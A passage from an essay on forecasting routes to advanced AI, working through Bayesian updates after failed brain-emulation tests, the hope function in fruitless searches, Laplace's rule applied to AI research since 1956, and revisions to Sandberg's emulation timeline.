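Suppose that v for emulation is 50 percent, and a team builds a model of a fly's brain with complete wiring and molecular data. The test is whether the simulated fly learns to avoid an odour paired with a shock. Suppose the chance of failure is 30 percent if emulation is viable and 90 percent if it isn't. If the model fails, v should fall to

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25.

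If the team instead tries too early, with poor data, the chance of failure might be 80 percent if the route is viable and 95 percent if it is not. A failure would then lower v only to 46 percent, but a success would raise it to 80 percent, because a model would rarely pass such a hard test if the route were not viable. In both cases, a failure would hardly affect v for scaling, which does not depend on inferring how neurons behave from their structure.

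### Updating after years without success

A puzzle in *Sock dresser search* shows how a long wait should affect a forecast. There is an 80 percent chance that your socks are in a dresser with eight drawers, or 10 percent for each drawer. You search six drawers and find nothing. That leaves two drawers, which started at 10 percent each, and the rest of the room, which started at 20 percent. The chance that the socks are in the dresser has fallen from 80 to 50 percent, but the chance that they are in the next drawer has risen from 10 to 25 percent. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, note that people find this combination counterintuitive.

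Years without success can lower the probability that a route is viable, v, while raising the chance that it succeeds in the following year. Suppose that v is 50 percent and that, if the route is viable, somebody is equally likely to complete it in any of the next 40 years. One year without success lowers v to 49.4 percent, and ten years lower it to 43 percent. Over those ten years, the chance of success in the following year rises from 1.25 to 1.4 percent, because fewer years remain.

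Suppose instead that the search never runs out of places to look, so a viable route has a 2.5 percent chance of success every year, however long people have been trying. After ten years without success, v is 44 percent, nearly the same as before, but the chance of success in the following year has fallen to 1.1 percent. Scanning a brain is more like searching drawers, since engineers can list the remaining work and tick it off. Searching for an unknown learning algorithm is closer to the case with a constant yearly chance, because nobody knows how many ideas are left to try.

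Continued funding is poor evidence that a route is viable. In Benkert and Letina's model, a researcher who starts a search should continue until they find the innovation, even though it may not exist.

Davidson has also built a forecast from the record of past failures, without considering particular routes. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, the method uses versions of Laplace's rule, which in its simplest form gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding after n failures and no successes. Counting each of the 70 years since 1956 as one failed attempt gives a 1.4 percent chance for the next year. The forecast depends on what counts as an attempt, and it moves much earlier if growth in computing counts as well as years.

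How much a year without success should lower v also depends on whether anyone expected success by then. Sandberg's model gave emulation a 2.4 percent chance of arriving before 2040, assuming it arrives at all, so its absence in 2026 is almost no evidence against it. A missed milestone is a better reason to revise F. The model assumed that serious work on scanning whole brains would start within 30 years of 2014. If every date in that period was equally likely, the average start date was 2029. If the work has still not begun by the end of 2026, the average moves to about 2035, and each further year of delay adds six months.
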